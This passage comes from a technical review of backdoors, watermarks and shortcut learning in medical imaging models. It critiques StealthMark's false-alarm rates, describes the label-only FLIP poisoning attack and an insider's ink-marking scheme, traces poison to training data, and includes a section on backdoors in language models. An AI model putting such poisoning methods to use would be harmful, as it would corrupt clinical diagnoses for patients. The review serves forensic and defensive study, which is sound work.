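| Colour patch | 14.93% | 15.79% | 0.0073% |
| Noise | 15.20% | 35.74% | 0.00% |

When the trigger was black edges, the detector flagged about half of the clean images. The other triggers caused fewer false alarms, though the detector still flagged at least one in seven clean images for the first two networks.

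The two smallest figures for SAM cannot be right as printed. One image out of 798 is 0.125%, far more than the printed 0.0012%. The table may show fractions with a percentage sign added by mistake, in which case the rates would be 0.12% and 0.73%, or about one image and six images. The 0.00% for noise is also uncertain. Even if all 798 images were clean and none set off the detector, the true rate could be as high as 0.4% at the 95% confidence level.

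### What one response is worth

A response is informative only if triggered images cause it more often than clean ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a single response. For nnU-Net on colonoscopy images, the published rates give the following:

| Trigger | Triggered images that respond | Clean images that respond | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black edge | 61.34% | 55.94% | 1.10 |
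| Noise | 72.01% | 15.20% | 4.74 |
| Text | 90.12% | 23.81% | 3.78 |
| Colour patch | 88.78% | 14.93% | 5.95 |

If an image is equally likely to be triggered or clean, a response to a black edge raises the probability that it is triggered from 50% to 52%, and a response to a colour patch raises it to 86%. Swin-UNet gives similar ratios for these two triggers (1.11 and 5.22), while SAM's ratio for black edges is 1.77.

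Repeating the test would help, but black edges would require many images. Suppose the owner wants odds of 100 to 1 that a model responds to the trigger rather than at the clean rate whatever the image contains. Counting both responses and failures to respond, the owner would need an average of about 770 images with black edges but only three or four with colour patches. These numbers assume that the images are independent, which is doubtful for colonoscopy. According to *PraNet* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2020), the source of this arrangement of the data, 380 of the test images come from only 15 short video sequences.

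The difference between 61.34% and 55.94% may be due to chance. With 399 images in each group, a difference this large would arise about one time in eight if the trigger had no effect (p = 0.12). Yu and colleagues report a p-value of $10^{-13}$ for this case. Their test was meant to show that the model's predictions differ between triggered and clean images, so it presumably used more than the detector's yes-or-no answers.

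The meaning of the response rate is also not entirely clear. Yu and colleagues define it as the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. When they nearly eliminated the signal by setting $\delta$ to 0.001, the rate fell only to 50.70%. This is close to what guessing would give if the rate were the detector's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of triggered and clean images. If so, the ratio for black edges would rise to 1.41, but the text trigger would have to work on 104% of triggered images, so this interpretation cannot be right for every entry in the tables.

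In either case, a high response rate is hard to interpret without the clean rate. SAM's response rate for colour patches fell from 98.16% to 72.09% after further training on a quarter of the original training data without triggers, as a thief might do. The paper gives no clean rate for the retrained model, so the remaining 72% could be strong or weak evidence.

### Whether artefacts explain the results

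Yu and colleagues attribute the false alarms to natural artefacts that look like the triggers. They give the same explanation for the damage that conventional backdoors did to segmentation. The table shows nnU-Net's Dice overlap, as a percentage, when the trigger was a black edge.

| Collection | Training images | No watermark | Conventional backdoor | StealthMark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colonoscopy | 1,160 | 71.39 | 29.26 | 64.32 |
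| Retina | 2,296 | 50.10 | 48.69 | 49.64 |
| Heart ultrasound | 7,002 | 92.28 | 90.43 | 91.37 |
| Heart MRI | 10,210 | 94.73 | 89.09 | 92.83 |

The conventional backdoor lowered the score by 42 points on colonoscopy images and by less than 2 on heart ultrasound. StealthMark did much less damage, though its 7-point loss on colonoscopy images is not negligible.

The explanation is plausible because black edges are common in endoscopy and caused the most false alarms in all three networks. SAM is the most persuasive case, because its detector responded to 43% of clean images when the trigger was a black edge and to almost none with the other triggers. A general weakness of the network would probably have affected the results for all four triggers.

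However, Yu and colleagues did not test the explanation directly or report the false positive rate separately for images with and without a natural black border. If borders cause the false alarms, the rate should be much higher in images that have them, and cropping them out should reduce it. An overall rate of 56% could also arise if the detector fired equally often on both kinds of image.

Colonoscopy might be difficult for other reasons. It had the smallest training set, and since half of the images carried the trigger, only about 580 clean ones remained. The networks also trained on just two public collections, while 636 of the 798 test images (80%) came from three others. Fan and colleagues found that a U-Net with no backdoor had a Dice overlap of about 0.82 on the two familiar collections and 0.51, 0.40 and 0.71 on the unfamiliar ones.

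Unfamiliar images could set off StealthMark without containing anything that looks like a trigger. A network with low confidence about where a polyp ends may give the background slightly raised probabilities, which are the signal that the detector measures. Reporting the false positive rate separately for the familiar and unfamiliar collections would help show how much this matters.

The results for retinal photographs also suggest that artefacts are not the full explanation. Yu and colleagues describe both retinal photographs and colonoscopy images as difficult to segment and as naturally containing patterns similar to some triggers. Yet across the five networks, the conventional black-edge backdoor lowered scores by 1 to 8 points on retinal photographs and by 22 to 54 points on colonoscopy images. One difference is that the retinal test images were randomly selected from the same six collections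 as the training images.

The losses in Dice overlap don't follow the false positive rates either. SAM's detector almost never responded to clean images when the trigger was a colour patch, but the conventional patch backdoor reduced SAM's Dice overlap from 90.52 to 55.07. The black edge, which had a 43% false positive rate, reduced it less, to 65.71. The comparison is indirect because the false positive rates come from StealthMark models and the Dice scores from conventional ones. Some of the damage probably came from failed training. On heart ultrasound, SAM's score fell from 95.30 to the same 72.26 with the patch and noise backdoors, which suggests that it learned to give much the same poor outline for every image.

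Yu and colleagues argue that a false alarm in StealthMark is harmless to patients because the outline does not change. For example, they report that SAM scored 90.02 on falsely activated images and 90.52 on clean ones. But the same two numbers appear in their main results as the overall scores of the model with and without the watermark, so they do not show how well the model outlined the images that set off the detector.

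### The missing test on unmarked models

The likelihood ratios above help to decide whether an image carries the trigger when the model is known to have the watermark. In an ownership dispute, the owner has added the trigger to the images, and the question is whether the model has the watermark. The relevant test therefore compares the owner's model with independent models on triggered images. Yu and colleagues write that the watermark's effect is "typically absent" from other models, but they don't report testing any.

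An independent colonoscopy model could respond to the owner's trigger for at least two reasons. It might be less confident and give higher background probabilities to everything. Or it might have learned a shortcut based on black borders from the same public images, and react when the owner adds one. The owner would then accuse a rival of theft, when the two models responded alike because both had trained on pictures from similar equipment.

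In *X-Mark*, Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026) did run this control for a watermark that protects a dataset of chest X-rays. They faintly altered 10% of the films labelled "No Finding", each in a different way, and left the labels alone. A model trained on these films should learn to associate the changes with the absence of disease. To check a suspected model, the dataset's owner adds similar changes to 100 films that show disease and measures how much the probability of "No Finding" rises.

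| Model and watermark tested | Average rise in probability | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on the watermarked films, correct watermark | 0.84 | $10^{-53}$ |
| Trained on the watermarked films, a different watermark | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Never trained on the watermarked films, correct watermark | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The innocent model in the last row reacted quite strongly. It escaped a false accusation only because the test required a rise of more than 0.25, rather than any rise at all. The published figures imply that a margin of 0.20 would have given a p-value of about 0.02, low enough to accuse it. With an earlier method that Kulkarni and colleagues used for comparison, the innocent model's probability rose by 0.29 and the p-value was 0.058, even with the margin of 0.25.

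Kulkarni and colleagues think the changes resemble features that classifiers naturally learn from X-rays. Their method makes this likely, because they trained the network that produces the changes to fool an ordinary classifier. They suggest that changes unlike anything in normal X-rays might solve the problem, although a thief would probably find such changes more easily.

The number of responses needed to establish ownership depends on the trigger and the data. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, tested 100 randomly generated sets of trigger images on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. They set each threshold so that an unmarked model would pass it about 5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the threshold was 7% of trigger images for a stamped pattern and 49% for noise. On ImageNet, it was 0.2% for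 the stamped pattern and 2% for noise. They worked out these thresholds themselves because the papers they surveyed gave no method for doing so.

Some newer methods address false claims. *RandMark* (2026) starts by assuming that a suspected model has no watermark and sets a threshold that limits how often an unmarked model would pass. *ActiveMark* (2025), which also covers segmentation, derives an upper limit on the probability of this error. A medical watermark would still need tests on real independent models, including some trained on images with the same natural artefacts.

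These tests would also offer some protection against dishonest owners. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and Szyller, 2023) showed that an accuser can search for inputs that make independent models respond as if they were stolen copies. Publishing a commitment in advance may not prevent this, because an accuser can prepare inputs that also work on models they have never seen. If the same inputs produced the response in several models known to be independent, a court would have good reason to reject the claim.

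## Working out whether a model was poisoned

Suppose a hospital discovers that its skin model calls harmless moles malignant when there is pen ink beside them. To establish whether somebody poisoned the model, investigators have to answer three questions:

1. Which pattern drives the response?
2. Which training data taught the model to respond to it?
3. Did anyone intend this?

Researchers can identify the pattern by changing it while leaving the rest of the image alone, as they did for side markers and calibration charts. They have also made good progress in tracing responses back to training data. Intent is harder to establish because it depends on what people did and why, which a model's parameters don't record.

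Investigators might look for the relevant training data by collecting every image with ink in it, a set that *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* calls the feature's support. This set includes all the planted images if the attack fits that paper's definition, but it can miss data altered by an attack that changes only labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested one such attack, called FLIP. The attacker adds an ordinary backdoor to a private copy of the data, trains models on it and records how their parameters change. The attacker then searches for false labels that would make the parameters of a model trained on the untouched images change in the same way.

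In one test of the FLIP attack, 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 were changed. When a faint wave pattern was then added to test images from the class under attack, the model gave the attacker's answer for 99.7% of them, although no training image contained the wave. With a small corner patch as the trigger, the rate was only 32%, far below the 99.9% published for FLIP. Investigators who searched the training images for the wave would have found nothing and might have cleared the data.

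### Tracing a response to training images

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method that starts from a single wrong answer, such as a harmless inked mole that the model calls malignant. It also needs the model and all its training data:

1. For each training image, calculate how the parameters of the model's last layer would change if the model began to forget the image, meaning that it moved towards giving every class the same probability.
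2. Split the images into two clusters according to these changes.
3. Make the model forget one cluster while keeping its answers on the other training images, then test it on the inked mole again.
4. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, discard the cluster as innocent. Repeat the process with the remaining images until no more clusters can go.

If $x_a$ is the inked mole, $y_a$ the wrong answer, $F$ the original model and $F^-$ the model after forgetting the cluster, the condition for discarding it is

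$$\mathcal{L}\big(F^-(x_a),\, y_a\big) \le \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_a),\, y_a\big)$$

The method works with groups of images because a single poisoned image usually has little effect when hundreds of others train the model to do the same thing. For comparison, Shan and colleagues tried influence functions, which estimate the effect of each training image separately. On a CIFAR-10 backdoor, their precision (the share of flagged images that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images that they flagged) were both below 69%. The group method had 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall.

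The method worked almost as well when the trigger was a real object. In a collection of 762 face photographs, some people wore glasses that served as the trigger. The method found 97.1% of the poisoned photographs, with 99.5% precision. The ones it missed contributed little to the backdoor. Removing them lowered the attack success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs.

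Shan and colleagues also tested the method on errors not caused by poisoning, using ordinary mistakes and inputs altered to fool a clean model. It raised no false alarms. They reason that such errors depend on the training data as a whole, so making the model forget either cluster changes its answer and the method stops.

An error caused by a shortcut may behave differently. Suppose a model reports a collapsed lung because the film shows a chest drain, although the patient's lung has re-expanded. Making the model forget thousands of healthy films without drains would probably not correct this error, but making it forget the 600 films of treated patients might. The method would then correctly trace the error to those 600 films but wrongly label them as poison. The tests did not include errors of this kind.

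More recent methods can be even more accurate on artificial triggers. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test with 500 backdoored CIFAR-10 images and a different trigger for each of the ten classes. The paper's method retrieved the responsible images almost perfectly, while methods based on influence functions performed poorly.

Much of the newer research concerns language models. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) is about tracing malicious code suggestions to the training files that led a model to make them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports that gradient-based methods did poorly when the poisoned examples closely resembled clean ones, while a method that used the model's internal representations found nearly all the poisoned examples.

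Such methods can disagree even when each one calculates its result correctly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of training example $k$ on the model's behaviour for an input $q$ as

$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k) - B(q;\theta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ is the actual model, $\theta_k$ is the model that would have resulted from changing example $k$, and $B$ is the behaviour of interest. Investigators have to choose what to measure, what to change about the example, and how to simulate the new training. Removing an example and giving it more weight, for instance, can produce different rankings.

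The researchers tested this on a language model with a context-dependent backdoor. Some training examples paired the trigger with a wrong answer, while others contained the same trigger in a different context with the correct answer. When a method called TracIn ranked examples using the model's score for the wrong answer, 95% of the top-ranked examples were poisoned, compared with only 57% when it used the average loss over the whole response. The version using the wrong-answer score selected just 0.1% of the harmless examples that contained the trigger. A method that compared internal representations selected 21% of them, about twice as many as random selection.

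Retraining without the top tenth of examples in the better ranking cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. The method had therefore separated harmful from harmless carriers, which would also be useful for photographs of inked moles. But such a ranking cannot show whether anyone intended the harm, since it would be the same if faulty software had produced the false labels.

### Four explanations for the same photographs

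Suppose the trail leads to 300 training photographs of inked moles, almost all with the label "malignant". There are four possible explanations:

- Clinical routine: doctors drew on suspicious moles, and the photographs and labels are accurate.
- Careless assembly: somebody pooled photographs from clinics with different habits, or faulty software exported the wrong labels.
- Deliberate selection or relabelling: somebody chose genuine photographs, or changed their labels, to create the link.
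- Edited images: somebody added the ink to the image files to create the link.

The table shows what investigators would expect to find in each case.

| Evidence | Clinical routine | Careless assembly | Selection or relabelling | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels after an expert re-reads the images | Mostly correct | Correct after pooling, wrong after a faulty export | Correct after selection, wrong after relabelling | Either |
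| Appearance of the pattern | Varies | Varies | Varies | Often identical |
| Comparison with the hospital's original file | Same image | Same image | Same image | Different pixels |
| Contributor and period | Often many | Often one source or software version | May match one person's access | May match one person's access |
| Same link in the hospital's other data | Present | Usually absent | Absent or weaker | Usually absent |

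Wrong labels are strong evidence against clinical routine as the explanation, provided they are more common among the inked photographs than elsewhere. Medical labels contain errors anyway, so experts should also re-read a sample of photographs without ink. Hiding the ink would help, because it could sway a dermatologist as well as a model. Biopsy results are better evidence than re-reading. In the pen-mark experiment, most of the labels were false, so the difference in error rates would have been obvious.

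A large collection may contain too many images for experts to re-read, so investigators need a way to choose which ones to check. One approach is to select images whose label differs from that of most of their nearest neighbours, the images most similar to them. Dey and Islam found that the result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. The AUROC for finding false labels was 0.546, little better than guessing, when they used the poisoned model's internal representations, and 0.967 when they used a public network that had never seen the labels.

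This is probably because the poisoned model had learned to treat the mislabelled images as belonging to their false class. These results come from an attack that made a CIFAR-10 model classify dogs as cats. A network trained on everyday pictures might be less useful for images of skin moles.

False labels alone do not show whether an attacker or faulty software produced them. Investigators could rerun the old export software on the original clinical records. If it produces the same false labels, they need not assume an attack, though they would still have to check who wrote the software's faulty rule.

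Identical pixels don't prove poisoning. They suggest that somebody copied a pattern into the files, because real ink differs from one patient to the next, but ultrasound machines also draw identical text and calipers, and many X-ray systems add side markers digitally. Variation doesn't rule out poisoning either. The people in the face photographs really wore the glasses that served as the trigger, so its appearance varied as any physical object's would.

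The file's history can often show whether somebody edited the image. If the hospital's archive still has the original and it shows no ink, someone added the ink later. Medical image files usually record the machine and date, which can reveal that the malignant and benign photographs came from different sources. However, developers often remove this information to protect patients' privacy or lose it when they convert files to ordinary picture formats.

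Looking at each contributor's images separately can reveal a pattern that is invisible in the whole collection. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 250 poisoned images among a million from 50 hospitals. They make up 0.025% of the collection, but if they all come from one hospital that supplied 20,000 images, they make up 1.25% of that hospital's images.

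Poisoning is harder to trace in federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model on their own images and exchange only parameter changes. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, developed a method for identifying the responsible participants after an attack. They found that existing defences used during training often had limited success when participants' data differed greatly, as hospitals' data usually do. A pattern that appears mostly in one hospital's images is also ambiguous evidence, because that hospital may be the only one that uses violet ink. A sudden change that coincides with one employee's access would be more suspicious, unless something else, such as a new camera, could explain it.

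Independent data from the same hospital are the best test of whether clinical routine could have produced the link between ink and melanoma. Investigators could take photographs of patients outside the training set straight from the hospital's archive and count how often ink appears with each diagnosis. If ink is about as common beside benign moles as beside melanomas, clinical routine cannot explain a large training set in which it appears almost only beside melanomas, but careless pooling or deliberate selection could. If the archive shows the same link as the training set, clinical routine is enough to explain it, though an attacker could still have chosen ink because routine would explain the link.

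Retraining without the inked photographs tests whether the model learned its response from them. It does not help investigators choose among the four explanations, since the response should weaken in every case. Investigators should also retrain without the same number of randomly chosen photographs, to see how much of the change comes from having less data.

Retraining tests also need a clean baseline. In experiments by Dey and Islam, a model trained on correct labels still classified 6.1% of dog pictures with the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of truck pictures as deer. If the response after retraining is well above this baseline, it may have another cause, such as a pre-trained network or the labels on photographs without ink. The pattern may also cause errors in the new model, as calibration charts did even after researchers had removed them from the training images.

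### What an alarm is worth

How seriously investigators should take a suspicious finding depends partly on how common poisoning is, which nobody knows. There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a medical imaging model in clinical use.

The attacks described in the medical literature are hypothetical or come from experiments. Abtahi and colleagues present eight detailed scenarios and state that none is based on a documented incident. In an interview with Karolinska Institutet (2026), the researchers said the same about the scenario in which fake patients feed scripted histories into medical records. *When your AI reads the ransom note*, AuntMinnieEurope's report on a radiology conference session, also illustrates poisoning with a research study, on medical misinformation in a language model's training data.

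The *Incident Report* on the website AI Security Wire describes a case closer to a real attack, in which somebody altered 340 to 400 chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the East of England over about six weeks in 2026 so that a screening model would miss findings. The report names neither the trust nor the model's supplier, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed it. Even if the account is true, this was evasion rather than poisoning, because the attacker altered images sent to an already trained model, not its training data.

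The absence of known cases does not show that poisoning never happens, since few hospitals look for it and those that find it may not publish. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 medical models is poisoned, and that a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. That false positive rate is between those of ABS with and without EX-RAY in the second TrojAI round.

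Among a million models, the detector would flag 900 of the 1,000 poisoned ones and 199,800 of the 999,000 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model is poisoned is therefore

$$\frac{900}{900 + 199{,}800} \approx 0.45\%$$

The alarm has made poisoning 4.5 times as likely in terms of odds, but it is still very unlikely.

Now suppose that experts re-read the training images with the suspicious pattern and find that many have false labels. If this happens with 60% of flagged models that somebody poisoned and 0.3% of flagged models that nobody did, its likelihood ratio is 200. The odds become

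$$\frac{900}{199{,}800} \times 200 \approx 0.90$$

which is a probability of about 47%. Poisoning is now a serious possibility, though still slightly less likely than not.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of poisoned models:

| Models poisoned | Probability after the alarm | Probability after re-reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.045% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.45% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.3% | 90% |

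The likelihood ratio of 200 is just as uncertain. It has to be estimated from models that the detector has already flagged, because the same accident can cause both the alarm and the false labels. If faulty exports produced mislabelled images in 1.5% of flagged clean models instead of 0.3%, the likelihood ratio would be 40 and the probability of an attack only 15%. Multiplying likelihood ratios as if the alarm and the false labels were independent would then greatly overstate that probability.

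A probability of 47% is more than enough reason to stop using the model while investigators look further, but far from enough to accuse an employee. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should not be blamed for natural backdoors that arise because two classes look alike. The same caution applies to blaming a hospital that recorded its patients' treatment accurately.

Traceback results need care because an attacker can manipulate them. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which somebody designs an input so that traceback leads to an innocent contributor. They recommend that a person confirm the findings before anyone takes lasting action, and that records of each image's origin be tamper-resistant.

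### When a real attack looks like a known artefact

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake. Doctors and developers know that drains and ink can act as shortcuts, so they may explain away a planted pattern as another accidental shortcut. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical radiology model that misses early lung cancers mainly in certain groups of patients. An insider poisoned it with about 250 images, but the errors resemble known health disparities, so nobody suspects an attack until years later.

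Correct labels do little to rule out poisoning. In the calculation above, 40% of poisoned models had no suspicious labels, compared with 99.7% of clean ones. Finding none would lower the probability of poisoning after an alarm only from 0.45% to about 0.18%. A test would have to detect nearly every attack for a negative result to lower that probability by much more.

The hardest attacks to recognise use correct labels and real clinical objects. Abbasi and colleagues note that correct-label attacks can evade ordinary spectral filters as well as label checks. Using a real object such as ink as the trigger leaves even fewer clues, because ink varies naturally and may already be somewhat more common beside melanomas.

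The insider with the chest X-rays deleted images, but an attacker would not need to. Suppose a clinic's photographer wants a future model to depend on ink, so they draw around every mole that the doctor considers a probable melanoma, and no others. The ink is in the original files, the diagnoses are correct, and no images are missing. A careful photographer who wanted to help the doctor find the right mole might do the same.

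Comparing the photographer's patients with those of colleagues could show that the habit was unusual, and retraining could show that it affected the model. To establish intent, investigators would need further evidence, such as a message in which the photographer explained the plan or proof that the photographer later used the ink to get a false diagnosis. Without such evidence, the cause is unknown, and investigators would not have grounds to call the pattern natural.

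### Records and official guidance

The images alone may not show whether a model was poisoned, so investigators may also need the hospital's records. Abtahi and colleagues report that medical archives often lack provenance tracking, a record of where each item came from and what happened to it. Privacy law can also hinder investigators, who may have to compare many patients' records. US and European rules allow such analysis under certain conditions, but most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies for fear of breaking them. The researchers consider this a practical obstacle rather than an insurmountable legal one.

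Recent guidance deals mainly with deliberate attacks. In November 2025, a working group of the US Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations, published guidance on AI security. According to Tamang, it lists model poisoning, data corruption and adversarial attacks as threats that require dedicated incident response and secure design. "Data corruption" could include accidents such as a faulty export, though the guidance treats it as a security threat. The term would not ordinarily cover a chest drain that doctors inserted for good reasons.

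A US executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, obtain cybersecurity tools. Tamang points out that the order does not mention data poisoning. The FDA's draft guidance covers accidental causes, but separately from poisoning.

Separate rules for each kind of problem are of limited help to a hospital that has just found a suspicious model response, because it does not yet know which kind it has. The validation team may destroy evidence of an attack if it retrains the model and deletes the old files, and a security team that checks only for intruders may miss a faulty export. Whoever responds first should therefore preserve the model, its training images and labels, earlier versions of the labels, the export software and the access logs.

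The hospital would also need a record of which images developers left out, who excluded each one, and why. Otherwise, deletions like the insider's could go unnoticed.

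## Removing the dependence on a pattern

A hospital can remove a model's dependence on ink before it knows what caused the dependence. False labels need the same correction whether they came from an attacker or from faulty software. The hospital does need to know which pattern the model relies on, which images contain it, and whether their labels are correct.

Attribution still helps keep the problem from coming back. Someone who planted one link between a pattern and a label may have planted others, or may still have access to the retraining data. If the backdoor came with a pre-trained network, correcting the hospital's own images may not remove it.

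### Taking the pattern out of the images

The easiest remedy is to crop the edges of an X-ray, which removes many side markers. Blacking out everything except the lungs also removes text and borders. Neither method removes a chest drain that crosses the lung or a difference in contrast that affects every pixel. Masking can also hide signs of disease, because fluid may collect outside the lung outline. Pahde and colleagues warn that artefacts can overlap the tissue the model needs to see.

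Painting over a mark removes it while keeping the rest of the image. Nauta and colleagues replaced the calibration charts in their benign training photographs with artificial skin, using a network they had trained to fill holes in chart-free photographs. They enlarged each hole slightly because a leftover rim of colour might have led the network to paint the chart back in.

The retrained classifier performed about as well as the original on the whole test set, with sensitivity falling from 0.902 to 0.868 and specificity rising from 0.750 to 0.775. Removing charts from benign test images changed 0.6% of the diagnoses, down from 21.1%. But pasting a chart beside a cancer still often changed the diagnosis, so the model had not learned to ignore charts. Pasting charts into training images of both classes might work better, though the researchers did not try it.

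Artificial skin could also become a new shortcut, since only benign images had charts to paint over. Nauta and colleagues saw little evidence of this. However, when they painted over random areas of test images without charts, the original model's sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870, while the retrained model's fell from 0.868 to 0.793. The paint sometimes covered part of a lesion, which would affect both models. The larger drop would be expected if the retrained model had begun to associate artificial skin with benign lesions. The researchers suggest painting over random areas in the training images if this problem arises.

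### Rebalancing the training data

Rebalancing changes how often the model sees each combination of pattern and diagnosis, without altering the images. In the invented collection of 10,000 chest X-rays, the largest group is the 8,910 films with neither a drain nor a collapsed lung. Developers could repeat films from the three smaller groups until each was as large as this one. The drain's likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the drain would no longer predict the label.

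However, each of the 90 films with only a drain would appear 99 times, and the model might memorise them. Half of the training films would show a collapsed lung, so developers would also have to adjust the model's probabilities to match the true share of 10%.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens compared rebalancing with methods that separate the features inside a network. They trained models to detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays selected so that 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. In the most demanding test set, they reversed the proportions. They did the same with retinal scans, where the task was to find drusen (deposits under the retina) and the misleading cue was an artificial filter that imitated acquisition noise.

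The feature-separation methods divide the network's internal representation into a part $z_1$ for the disease and a part $z_2$ for the misleading cue. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the average classification loss for the two tasks and $D$ measures how strongly the parts depend on each other. One choice for $D$ is distance correlation, which is zero only if they are independent. The table gives the AUROC on the reversed test sets. It also shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover the misleading cue from the disease part, where 50% would be guessing.

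| Training | Chest X-ray AUROC | Retinal scan AUROC | Sex recovered | Filter recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalanced | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 80% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 77% |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 55% |

Rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement on chest X-rays. Adding distance correlation helped more on the retinal scans, where the filter was still almost as easy to recover after rebalancing. Another separation method, based on mutual information, did about as well without rebalancing (0.85 and 0.97). All of these methods require developers to know the misleading cue and label it in every training image.

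*MIMM-X* (2025) gives a less favourable result for rebalancing. The task was again pleural effusion, but three factors, including sex and age, correlated with it. Rebalancing raised accuracy from 57.4% to 69.4% on films with reversed correlations and lowered it from 85.4% to 74.2% on the ordinary validation films. Accuracy on balanced films hardly changed (71.5% and 71.4%), so rebalancing had redistributed the errors without improving the model overall. The paper's own feature-separation method scored 70.2% on the reversed films and 81.7% on the validation films, a similar gain with a smaller loss.

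If a hospital's validation films contain the same correlation as the training films, part of the model's original validation score came from the shortcut. A lower score after the repair may therefore reflect the loss of the shortcut, though the hospital might see it as damage from the repair.

### Penalising attention outside the lungs

Developers can also train a model to focus on the relevant part of an image. In their first 2026 study, Batchuluun and colleagues used lung masks to supervise the heatmaps of chest X-ray classifiers. They trained a second network to distinguish real lung masks from the classifier's heatmaps. They trained the classifier to diagnose the film correctly and to produce a heatmap that the second network would classify as a real mask. Only training requires the masks and the second network, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

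The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct, rose by 0.020 to 0.032 in all nine network designs. For DenseNet-121, it rose from 0.898 to 0.926, while the share of heat outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%. DenseNet-121 correctly classified more COVID-19 films (467 of 500, up from 425) but fewer films with other lung opacities (449 of 500, down from 463). In some misclassified films, its attention had become too narrow and missed relevant parts of the lung.

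These gains are uncertain because near-copies of training films may be in the test set. The researchers also did not test whether adding or removing a side marker changed the diagnosis. A lung mask cannot discourage a model from using a chest drain, since much of the drain lies inside the mask.

The follow-up by Batchuluun and colleagues replaced the second network with a simpler penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = \max(0,\; A_{\text{out}} - A_{\text{in}})$$

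Here $A_{\text{out}}$ and $A_{\text{in}}$ are the amounts of heat outside and inside the lungs. The penalty applies only when more than half of the heat lies outside, so the model can still use some context. F1 rose from 0.899 to 0.931, but the penalty may have contributed little, because even with ordinary training most of the heat was inside the lungs on average, and the penalty would have been zero for many films. The researchers also added a second penalty, for relying too heavily on shape, texture or brightness alone, but did not report each penalty's separate effect.

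### Changing a finished model

Full retraining can be expensive, and a hospital that bought its model may not have the training data. Pahde and colleagues describe several alternatives. One method fine-tunes the model with a penalty whenever small changes to the pixels of a marked artefact would affect its answer. This requires a mask for every artefact. Another looks for a direction $h$ in the model's internal representation that corresponds to the artefact, and needs to know only which images contain it. If $a$ is the representation of an image and $h$ has length 1, the simplest correction is

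$$a' = a - (h^\top a)\,h$$

which removes the part of the representation along that direction without any further training.

The same direction can help find the affected images. Pahde and colleagues ranked images by $h^\top a$ and found rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. Finding these images could also make rebalancing more practical.

Removing the direction that represents an artefact can cause "collateral damage" when a valid feature shares that direction. In a skin model, for example, removing the direction for violet ink might also weaken the model's response to the blue-grey pigment of some melanomas. A more cautious version applies the correction only to images that appear to contain the artefact. This protects other images, but the model's response to a melanoma with ink beside it could still be weakened.

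### Whether injected backdoors are easier to remove

Liu and colleagues, who developed EX-RAY, argue that injected backdoors are easier to remove than natural ones. Removing a model's response to a planted polygon need not harm its performance. But a model that distinguishes hummingbirds from juncos has to respond to a junco's beak, so removing that response would make it worse at its task.

The researchers tested this on five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models. For each model, they reconstructed a trigger, stamped it on images of the class under attack, and fine-tuned the model to stop associating the trigger with the target class. They then reconstructed the trigger again. If the new one had to be larger, the backdoor had become harder to exploit.

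| Backdoor | Trigger size before | Trigger size after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural | 25.8 | 60.2 | 88.7% | 85.9% |
| Injected | 19 | 97 | 86.4% | 85.4% |

The injected triggers grew about fivefold and the natural ones a little more than twofold, with a greater loss of accuracy. This supports the argument only weakly, because the evidence comes from ten models and an indirect measure of success. Liu and colleagues describe the results as initial insights.

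Tao and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which removes the units least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the model on a small clean set. Natural patch triggers worked as well afterwards as before. The researchers explain that natural backdoors use features from ordinary training data, so the units involved are also active on clean images.

Hardening, which keeps constructing new triggers during retraining and teaches the model to resist them, worked better. It reduced the success rate of natural patch triggers from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers that filled half the picture with material from another class still worked every time. Natural backdoors that depend on superficial features can therefore be removable, but those based on the real content of a class are much harder to remove. Tao and colleagues did not apply hardening to injected backdoors, so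 the size of the difference between natural and injected backdoors remains unclear.

The resemblance between birds is also a poor model for most medical artefacts, since ink does not look like a melanoma, nor a tube like a collapsed lung. Liu and colleagues recognise that some natural backdoors come from biased datasets and that better data can reduce them. A shortcut based on ink may therefore be fairly easy to remove if developers can find enough photographs that break the link between ink and melanoma.

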